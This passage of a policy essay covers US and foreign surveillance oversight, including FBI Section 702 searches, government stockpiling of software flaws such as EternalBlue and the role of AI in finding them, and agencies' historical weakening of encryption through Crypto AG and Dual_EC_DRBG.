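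The FBI changed its systems from 2021, and the number of searches fell sharply.

| Year to November | Search terms for Americans | Main changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | Employees must opt in to Section 702 data; lawyers approve large batches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers approve all batches; penalties for repeated errors |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a supervisor or lawyer approves every search for an American |
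| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 law |

The figures for 2022 come from *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, and the rest come from ODNI. For 2021, the FBI reported up to 3.4 million searches, but that figure included duplicates and some very large batches connected with a single hacking investigation.

Congress wrote many of the FBI's changes into law in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702 for two years. The law also banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, kept political appointees out of the approval of sensitive searches, and required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House on a 212-212 vote.

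The same law expanded the programme by adding drug trafficking to the permitted purposes and widening the definition of the companies that must help. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits, told Congress that the new definition covered a "dizzying range" of businesses. The government says it has used the definition narrowly, but a future government could use it more broadly without going back to Congress.

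The inspector general found that the FBI had implemented all the new rules on searches, and that "widespread" violations appeared to have stopped. Most of the remaining violations were mistakes such as typing errors. But he could review only one year, and he relied on the Justice Department's own judgements about which searches were lawful. He would not conclude that the problems were over. The FBI's internal auditing office, which he considered useful, was short of staff, and the FBI was folding it into another division. Some officials worried instead that employees were now so afraid of making mistakes that they avoided searches they ought to run.

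### The unpublished ruling

Official reports since 2024 have put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5 to 98.9 percent. These rates cover only the searches that the FBI's systems record as searches for an American. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued a ruling that casts doubt on whether the systems record all such searches. The ruling is still secret, so the public knows about it only from news reports and what members of Congress have been able to say.

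An analyst might search for a foreign target, get thousands of messages, and then use a filter to show only the ones involving a particular American. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a *New York Times* report that the court considered this a search for that American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Analysts had been using them without the approvals, written reasons and records that the 2024 law requires. The Brennan Center says that the FBI adopted one such filter after the Justice Department had shut down a similar tool, and that the NSA and CIA reportedly use filters too. If so, the 2025 search counts are too low, and auditors could not have checked the uncounted searches.

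Staff at the oversight board thought the privacy risk from the FBI's earlier filter was probably minimal, because analysts could already see most of the same messages in their original results. They seem right about access, but the 2024 rules also require employees to justify singling out an American, and the filter lets them do so without giving a reason.

The 2024 law gave the government 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. The government missed the 13 September deadline. The Justice Department is reportedly appealing. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Wyden (2026) said the ruling describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and complained that the administration had already refused the Senate Intelligence Committee leaders' request to publish it.

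Wyden has also warned about a separate secret interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that some journalists confused the two. His warning about the Patriot Act proved justified, which is a reason to take this one seriously, but outsiders cannot yet tell what the interpretation allows.

### What the programme is worth, and who checks

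The agencies make a much better case for Section 702 than they did for collecting phone records. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the president's main intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The agencies credit Section 702 with helping to stop an Islamic State-inspired attack on a concert in Europe, and with revealing a Chinese attempt to hack an American transport hub.

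Searches for Americans have helped too. In 2023 the FBI identified an American who was researching infrastructure sites to attack, searched the data for information about him, and disrupted the possible attack in less than a month.

These examples come from the agencies, and the 63 percent figure does not show how often Section 702 provided something that other sources could not. But in July 2014, when the board was more independent, it found strong evidence that Section 702 was valuable. It reported about 30 cases in which the programme had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. Six months earlier, it had dismissed the phone programme. This difference in the board's findings helps explain why the phone programme ended and Section 702 survived. So the survival of a power is not, by itself, evidence that nobody is checking it.

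In 2023 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the surveillance court individually approve each search for information about Americans. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. Only Beth Williams remained, too few members for the board to act formally. Two of the removed members sued. A federal judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

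The board's staff therefore wrote the April 2026 report. Williams was the only member named on it, and no board with a quorum had approved it. The staff had access to classified material, and their report includes facts that are awkward for the FBI, such as a rise in searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But Williams had dissented from the 2023 recommendation, and no one was left on the board to argue for it.

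### The lapse and the fight over a warrant

Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 to extend it to 2029 without a warrant requirement, but the Senate refused to take up the bill. A short extension kept the law in force until 12 June, when it lapsed.

Collection continued because, under the 2008 law, orders already in force when the law expired, such as the surveillance court's March approval, remained valid. Companies must still obey the government's demands, and the court can still enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports. Warnings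 of an immediate loss of intelligence were wrong, at least about the volume collected.

The next deadline is 17 March 2027, when the court's approval runs out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government would then generally need an individual court order for each target, as under the 1978 Act. The programme has about 350,000 targets, so this requirement would end it in its present form. Goitein argues that the deadline is less firm, because applying for new certifications would extend the old ones until the court ruled.

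In June, two senior Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would not have to repeat Bush's programme, since the president has wide powers to spy abroad. But it could again replace rules made by Congress with rules that the president can change alone.

Much of the debate is over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against requiring one, on the grounds that the government does not need a warrant to read something it already lawfully holds, such as a suspect's tax return, and that the surveillance court has repeatedly held that these searches are not separate events under the Fourth Amendment. But a federal appeals court ruled in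 2019 that they are, and a judge in Brooklyn later found that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident had been unconstitutional, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

A warrant rule also faces a practical objection, because it would stop some searches altogether, including useful ones. Investigators often search the data early, to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, before they have the probable cause that a warrant requires. The failed 2024 amendment made exceptions for emergencies and for people who consented, such as hacking victims, but it would still have prevented some useful searches.

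The fall in searches has weakened the argument that judges could not cope with a warrant requirement. They could not have reviewed millions of applications a year, but 7,413 search terms is about 20 a day, and more than half of those in 2025 concerned people the FBI was already investigating. A warrant rule would also have to cover the filters, or analysts could avoid it as they avoided the 2024 rules. Even then, agencies would have another source. Wyden told the Senate in April that they buy from data brokers information that they would need a warrant to demand from a company (Congressional Record, 2026).

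Supporters of renewing Section 702 want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members who wanted a warrant rule would then probably have to vote against the whole bill to object. More than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan in a letter in November. One signatory, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, had argued in June that Congress should let the law expire if it would not add a warrant rule. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, gave supporters another reason to act before January, predicting that the Congress taking office then would pass a "very different" law.

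Clayton, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to act by 9 December. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and Congress had still not restored the law when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* appeared on 4 December. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reports that party leaders were considering that week whether to combine the defence bill with a government funding bill. Combining them would make it even harder to vote against the package.

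### Britain after Snowden

Snowden's documents also revealed that GCHQ was intercepting huge quantities of internet traffic from undersea cables. Campaigners and journalists challenged this, and in May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the British system in force at the time of the challenge had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. A minister, not an independent body, had approved the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms connected to a particular person.

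But the court held that a state may use bulk interception if independent safeguards apply from start to finish. One judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, complained that his colleagues had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe.

By then Parliament had replaced the old system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which openly authorised bulk interception and required a senior judge to approve a minister's warrants. The Act also took over powers from a 2014 emergency law, which Parliament had passed within a week so that phone and internet companies would keep storing customers' metadata. The emergency law was due to expire at the end of 2016, but the Act has no expiry date, so British ministers do not have to win a vote to keep these powers.

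## How agencies stockpile secret software flaws

Section 702 is less useful when messages are encrypted, or when the target is a computer inside a closed foreign network. An agency then has to break in, often by using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The agency doesn't need a company's help to do this, so no company can object in court the way Yahoo once did.

A spy agency's target usually runs the same software as everyone else. If the agency reports a flaw in that software, the maker can fix it for everyone, including the target. Keeping the flaw secret leaves every user exposed to anyone else who finds it.

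### From discovery to repair

In August 2026, researchers at a Californian security firm used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, according to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. They privately told PHP's developers, who spent two months preparing a fix. Four days before the news became public, Amazon spotted someone trying to exploit the flaw, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. It is not clear how that person knew about it.

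Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and many users install it late. After one fix was released, attackers were breaking into systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea within days. After a week, American operators had patched just over a quarter of their exposed services and Chinese operators only 4 percent. The NSA, acting as a defender, told organisations that could not patch immediately to take their websites offline.

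About 6 percent of the 207 exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied for RAND attacked products that their makers had stopped updating, so those flaws will never be fixed and the exploits will work for as long as anyone uses the products. Another 10 percent stopped working on current versions because programmers had rewritten the code for other reasons, apparently without noticing the flaw.

If an agency had found the PHP flaw first and kept it secret, its programmers might have needed a few weeks to write a working exploit (the median in RAND's data was 22 days). The agency could then have chosen targets from a large share of the world's websites. Its advantage would have lasted until someone else found the flaw, a victim noticed a break-in, an insider leaked the exploit or the agency decided to report it.

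### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft software, as Ablon and Bogart note. The enrichment plant at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet had to spread from one Windows computer to another until it reached the equipment controlling the centrifuges. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings.

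The program spread to many computers it was not designed to sabotage. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. Most suffered little harm, because the program did nothing destructive unless it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that President Bush had started the operation, code-named Olympic Games, and that President Obama had continued it. If that is right, two presidents and a small group of officials carried out sabotage against another country without a public debate or a vote in Congress. The operation set Iran back, though by how much is disputed, and Iran replaced many of the damaged machines within months.

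A Belarusian security firm discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and Microsoft then fixed the flaws. At least one of them was already public, because a Polish security magazine had described it in April 2009. Another became popular with other attackers. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that in 2016, six years after Microsoft fixed that flaw, almost a quarter of its users who encountered any exploit encountered one for it.

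### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, and one called the intelligence it produced "unreal". Some officials had thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft, but the NSA kept it secret.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to use. The public still doesn't know who they were or how they got the tools.

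WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, used EternalBlue to spread on 12 May. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage reached $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

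NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and destroyed their data. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The NSA is not solely to blame for the damage. North Korea and Russia launched the attacks, and Microsoft had released a fix two months before the first one. NotPetya also spread through stolen passwords, which let it reach some computers that had the fix. Still, if the NSA had reported the flaw within a year of first using it, most of the affected computers would have received the fix long before 2017.

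The NSA had also lost exclusive control of some of its tools before the leak. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. An agency can therefore lose a secret by using it, even if nobody steals or leaks it, and still believe it is safe.

### Who decides in Washington

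The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The Obama administration ran the process largely in secret. The Trump administration published the process's charter in November 2017, amid concern about the loss of classified hacking tools and their use in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017).

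Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw not publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. They have five business days to object, and the agencies that disagree then have seven more to reach a compromise. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides.

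The board meets monthly and has members from ten departments and agencies:

- the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Justice (including the FBI) and Homeland Security
- the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and the White House budget office.

If the members cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The members can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw or telling users how to protect themselves without describing it.

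The board weighs four kinds of interest. The first is defence, which covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether a fix would work. The second is the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, including whether agencies could get the same result another way. The third and fourth are the effects on American companies and on relations with allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but it gives no weights or scores.

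A flaw can stay outside the normal process if an agreement with a foreign government or a company restricts what the United States may do with it, or if it is part of a sensitive operation. The details of these exceptions are in a classified annex. Such an agreement can let an agency avoid the process by buying the use of a flaw without learning what it is. In 2016, the FBI paid an outsider to unlock the iPhone of a gunman who had killed people in San Bernardino, California. It said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details.

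The board includes departments with good reasons to want flaws fixed, such as Treasury, which worries about banks, and Energy, which worries about power stations. Some intelligence officials want fixes too. In *After the Flood*, written with the scholar Jason Healey, Daniel (2026) recalls that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some especially dangerous flaws. But every board member works for the president. No one from the courts, Congress or the company whose product is at risk takes part. A 2017 bill would have put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it, so a president can still rewrite the rules alone.

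Outsiders have almost no way to judge the results. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed internally, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Congress later required annual reports, and the only public figure so far comes from ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 it had first considered in earlier years, which shows that agencies do sometimes give up flaws they have held.

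The appendix doesn't state how many flaws agencies kept. They kept about four if the 39 disclosed flaws were 91 percent of the total, and about 350 if they were 10 percent. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says the law requires a classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review, so the intelligence committees in Congress should know more. The public appendix is also supposed to state how many disclosed flaws the makers have fixed, but the intelligence agencies do not collect that number.

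Healey estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days and added fewer than ten a year. He based the estimate on public statements and interviews, and nobody outside government has been able to check it.

### China's 48-hour rule

The American process covers flaws that government agencies find or acquire, while China's government also collects flaws that other people find. Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network equipment in China have had to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it. Few companies can write, test and distribute a fix in two days, so the state usually learns of a flaw while users are still exposed.

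The rule also bans researchers from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a component of a huge number of programs, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government.

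There is good evidence that the Ministry of State Security can see these reports. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, used Chinese government documents to trace the reports' path. The industry ministry shares them with China's national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include the security ministry's Beijing bureau. The security ministry also runs a separate national database of flaws, which the security company Recorded Future found in 2017 was unusually slow to publish some of the flaws that Chinese hackers were using.

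Linking the 2021 rule to particular attacks is harder. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and that the rule was probably one reason, but it did not trace any specific flaw from a company's report to a break-in.

In November 2018, before the rule existed, a Chinese researcher won $200,000 at a hacking contest in Chengdu for breaking into an iPhone. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that, according to American officials, Chinese intelligence used the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019.

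China's system concentrates this power more than the American one because the state gets the flaws without having to find or buy them and does not have to justify keeping them secret. The American board at least lets other departments object.

### How long does a flaw stay secret?

Keeping a flaw secret is easier to justify if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure the chance that someone else will, and their main estimates differ by a factor of two.

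Ablon and Bogart studied exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. These came from an anonymous research group whose products governments used and some of whose members had worked for states. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public and found that, in a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76 percent of those still in the group's collection. They concluded that keeping flaws secret could be reasonable, although even a small percentage found by outsiders might be unacceptable if the possible damage was severe.

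*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws that people had reported to the makers of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. Overall, 12.7 percent of the flaws had reports from at least two independent finders, with shares ranging from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android.

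The two teams measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared the stock of one skilled, secretive group with what became public. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two finders, including a maker's own staff. Many of those finders competed for the same rewards and used similar tools, so they were more likely to find the same flaws. But Herr and colleagues could see only matches made before a fix came out, because people rarely report a flaw the maker has already repaired. So their figure is probably too low for the flaws they studied, though it may still be too high for the obscure ones that spies prefer.

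An earlier version of their paper, from July 2017, put the rates for Android and the browsers at 15 to 20 percent a year. It also suggested that up to one-third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws the US government was keeping. The authors later found that some of their apparent matches were automatic duplicates or repeat reports by one person. They lowered the rates and removed the section about intelligence agencies, so the one-third estimate is unreliable.

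The rate matters because its effect compounds. If others find a share *r* of an agency's secret flaws each year, the share that only the agency knows about after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

| Share found by others each year | Where the rate comes from | Still exclusive after five years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Ablon and Bogart, typical year | 73% | 11 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | 51% | 5 years |
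| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 29% | just under 3 years |
| 50% | Assumption, for much faster searching | 3% | 1 year |

The first row fits Ablon and Bogart's own data poorly. Half of the 127 exploits they followed over time had become public after 5.07 years. In the formula, that corresponds to a rate of about 13 percent a year, almost the same as Herr and colleagues' figure. The 6 percent is lower partly because it is the median of yearly figures that varied a lot, and partly because the collection included flaws whose status was uncertain. The studies' results are therefore closer than their headline figures, and 13 percent is a better guide than 6 percent to how long the RAND exploits lasted.

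Neither study measured how often Russia or China finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what an American agency most needs to know. The Shadow Brokers leak provides a little evidence. Herr and colleagues report that one of five serious flaws in the leak had already appeared in other people's attacks, but they warn that nobody knows how typical those five were.

### What AI does to a stockpile

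AI can now find flaws much faster than people. If everyone has it, *r* should rise and flaws should stay secret for less time. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that software makers could use AI to find and fix so many flaws that governments run short of exploits (reported in Ofonagoro 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*).

But AI also helps an agency find replacements. If each year the agency adds *n* flaws and others find a share *r* of its stock, the stock settles at about *n*/*r*, where gains and losses balance. Three new flaws a year and a 6 percent loss rate give a stock of 50, in line with Healey's "dozens". If AI raises the loss rate to 50 percent, an agency that still finds three flaws a year will see its stock fall to six, while one that finds 25 will keep its stock at 50. An agency with a model that others lack might find 30 a year while still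 losing only 6 percent, and its stock would grow towards 500.

Who has access to the best models therefore matters as much as how good the models are. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model had found thousands of zero-days, 99 percent of them still unfixed, and limited access to a few dozen organisations, according to Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security*. The NSA was one of them. But such restrictions don't work for long. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that a researcher has since used Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download and run, to find new flaws.

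So far, attackers are not running out of flaws. The number of flaws published each month more than doubled between January and August 2026, from 5,045 to 10,740, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Over the same period, attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from eight in 2025. Better detection could explain part of the rise.

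One reason may be that software contains far more flaws than anyone has found. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security company's commentary published by Federal News Network, describes how the company's team reproduced some of Mythos's discoveries and then found 12 more zero-days in the same programs. The company sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the result. The result suggests that separate teams using AI can find the same flaws, which makes stockpiled flaws less likely to stay secret, but also that plenty remain to replace them.

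The other limit is repair. According to the same commentary, under 1 percent of the flaws Mythos discovered had complete fixes. The US government has set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said its promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Until reported flaws are fixed, any list of them is a kind of stockpile for whoever can read it, as it is in China.

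Widely available AI will probably shorten the time each flaw stays secret without ending the agencies' ability to hack. They would depend less on a store of old flaws and more on finding new ones quickly, which favours those with the best models and the most computing power. The American review schedule is better suited to a slower rate of discovery. Under the 2017 charter, the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret once a year. By then, others would have found about 6 percent of those flaws at a low rate of rediscovery, or 50 percent at a high one.

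## How agencies have shaped encryption and research on it

An agency that stockpiles software flaws depends on other people's mistakes. With encryption, agencies have often gone further and tried to shape the product. They have secretly weakened it, pressed for laws that make companies build in government access, and discouraged researchers from publishing work that might help foreign governments protect their messages.

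At the same time, the NSA has advised Americans on how to keep their own messages safe, and some of its advice was good. In the 1970s it helped IBM revise the Data Encryption Standard, which banks used for decades. According to an internal NSA history, the agency strengthened the design against every attack except trying every possible key, and then pushed for a shorter key. This left the standard safe from most people but not from an organisation with enormous computers. By 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a key in under three days.

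### Secretly weakened encryption

Governments in more than 120 countries bought encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company they trusted partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million. The NSA helped design machines whose scrambling looked random but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern.

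In the 1980s, roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers could read came from these machines, according to CIA records that the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. The United States read Iranian messages during the 1979 hostage crisis and passed Argentine ones to Britain during the Falklands War. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, so the operation gave its owners more power over smaller countries and allies than over their main rivals. Officials who knew about the operation could cite the Cold War as a reason for it, but they never had to justify it to voters.

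The BND sold its share in 1993, fearing exposure, after Iran imprisoned a Crypto AG salesman for nine months. He had known nothing about the weakness. The CIA remained an owner until 2018, when it sold the company's assets. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the weakness since 1993 and had also used it, without telling most of the government's ministers.

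A weakness in a public standard can spread to any product that follows it, whereas buying a company gives an agency access only to that company's customers. Encryption programs make their keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number formula written largely by NSA employees.

The formula has two fixed constants, P and Q, and the generator keeps a secret number. At each step, the generator multiplies the secret number by Q to make its output and by P to make its next secret number. Suppose, in ordinary arithmetic, that Q is 3, P is 21 and the secret number is 10, so the output is 30 and the next secret number is 210. Someone who knows that P is 7 times Q can multiply the output by 7 to get 210, and then calculate everything the generator will produce from then on.

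With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the multiplier by dividing. But the real P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying is easy and finding the multiplier afterwards is extremely hard. Whoever chooses the constants can start with Q, pick a multiplier *e*, and set P = *e*Q. If the secret number is *s*, the output is *s*Q. Multiplying that output by *e* gives *s*P, which gives the next secret number. The generator also removes 16 bits from each output, but a computer can very quickly try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits.

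Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew the multiplier, and the standard did not explain how the constants were chosen. In 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden on an NSA programme that cost about $250 million a year and influenced the design of commercial products. The *New York Times* connected the programme to this standard. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowing of any weakness.

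In 2007, researchers showed that Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard formula for generating the random numbers used in encryption, could contain a backdoor. The NSA has never confirmed that it planted one. Its former research director Michael Wertheimer later called the agency's failure to drop support for the formula after 2007 "regrettable". NIST advised people to stop using the formula in 2013 and removed it from its standard in 2015.

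In the Snowden documents, the NSA justifies such changes by saying that it can exploit the altered products while their security "remains intact" for "the consumer and other adversaries". A case at Juniper Networks shows the flaw in that argument. Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls, with its own constant in place of the standard Q. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced that constant with another. Because of a separate programming error, the firewalls also exposed the generator's raw output, so anyone who knew the multiplier for the new constant could decrypt traffic passing through them.

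Juniper discovered the change in December 2015. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that investigators had linked the intruders to a Chinese hacking group. The intruders could take over the same mechanism by changing one constant, without learning the NSA's multiplier. Senator Ron Wyden's office was told that the NSA had written a "lessons learned" report about the case, but the agency later said it could not find the report.

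### Access required by law

In April 1993 the Clinton administration openly proposed an encryption system that the government could unlock. The Clipper chip would scramble phone calls, and two government offices would each hold half the key to every chip. Police with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves. Officials argued that strong encryption without such access would protect drug traffickers and terrorists.

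Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, and few wanted to. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap, and anyone who objected to that access could download other encryption software. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the data that identified a chip's key to the police, which let them use the NSA-designed encryption without giving the government access. The administration had given up on the chip by about 1996.

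The FBI had much more success with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in October 1994. It requires phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps. It does not require them to decrypt messages for which they have no key. In 2005 regulators extended the law to broadband providers and some internet phone services, and it is still in force.

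Britain has gone further. Its Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order companies to maintain a way to hand over data, and bans the companies from revealing the order. In January 2025 the government gave Apple such an order over its Advanced Data Protection option, which encrypts cloud backups so that not even Apple can read them. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. The *Washington Post* revealed the order in February, and Apple withdrew the option in Britain.

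Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the British government had issued a new order, limited to British users. Apple had not built the access ministers wanted, but it had given them part of it, because it can read most ordinary backups and must hand them over in response to a valid legal demand.

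The police have a reasonable case for built-in access. A judge can approve a search for evidence of child abuse or a planned attack, and investigators may still be unable to read what they find. Built-in access also has an advantage over hacking, since the police normally have to go through a company, which leaves a record and gives someone outside government a chance to object. But the FBI weakened its case by exaggerating the problem. It said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in a year, then admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. The *Washington Post* reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

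Other people can also use access built for the authorities. Around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders in Vodafone Greece's network switched on wiretapping functions that Ericsson had built into the network's equipment for police use. They copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing these functions, so its staff had no easy way to see that they were on. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy employee whom they linked to the CIA.

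Twenty years later, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The intruders took large numbers of call records, intercepted the calls or messages of a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. That information could show China which of its agents the FBI was watching. Beijing denies involvement.

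Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against the 1994 law than campaigners sometimes suggest. The hackers seem to have got in mostly through unpatched equipment and stolen passwords, and the call records would have existed without the law. But the systems for handling wiretaps held especially valuable information for them to steal once they were inside. In December 2024, US cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, the kind of protection the FBI had complained about for years.

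### Influence over researchers

Governments did most serious research on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. More academics then began working on encryption, and the NSA could no longer assume it would know about every advance first.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the professional body that published many of these researchers' papers. He warned that presenting their work at an international conference could break export laws that classed encryption as a weapon. He did not mention his employer. The NSA said he had acted on his own, and a Senate inquiry found no evidence that the agency had told him to write. Hellman went to the conference anyway and presented two students' work himself to protect them from prosecution.

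The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the government forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions, on penalty of up to two years in prison. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a voice scrambler. Both protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

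The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried to negotiate. He argued that open research could help foreign governments protect messages that the United States was reading, and could expose weaknesses in American systems. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended a trial in which authors would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and had to explain why, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, published a dissent arguing that any such restraint was unnecessary and would discourage research.

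Researchers sent the NSA dozens of papers in the scheme's early years, and it rarely asked for changes. The scheme faded as the field grew. Foreign researchers had no reason to take part, banks and software companies needed public research, and the internet made it hard to enforce a request to hold back a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it online. The government loosened most of its export controls on encryption in 2000.

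So the scheme gave the NSA some early warning but little control, because it could not keep an idea secret when dozens of people in different countries could come up with it.

### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

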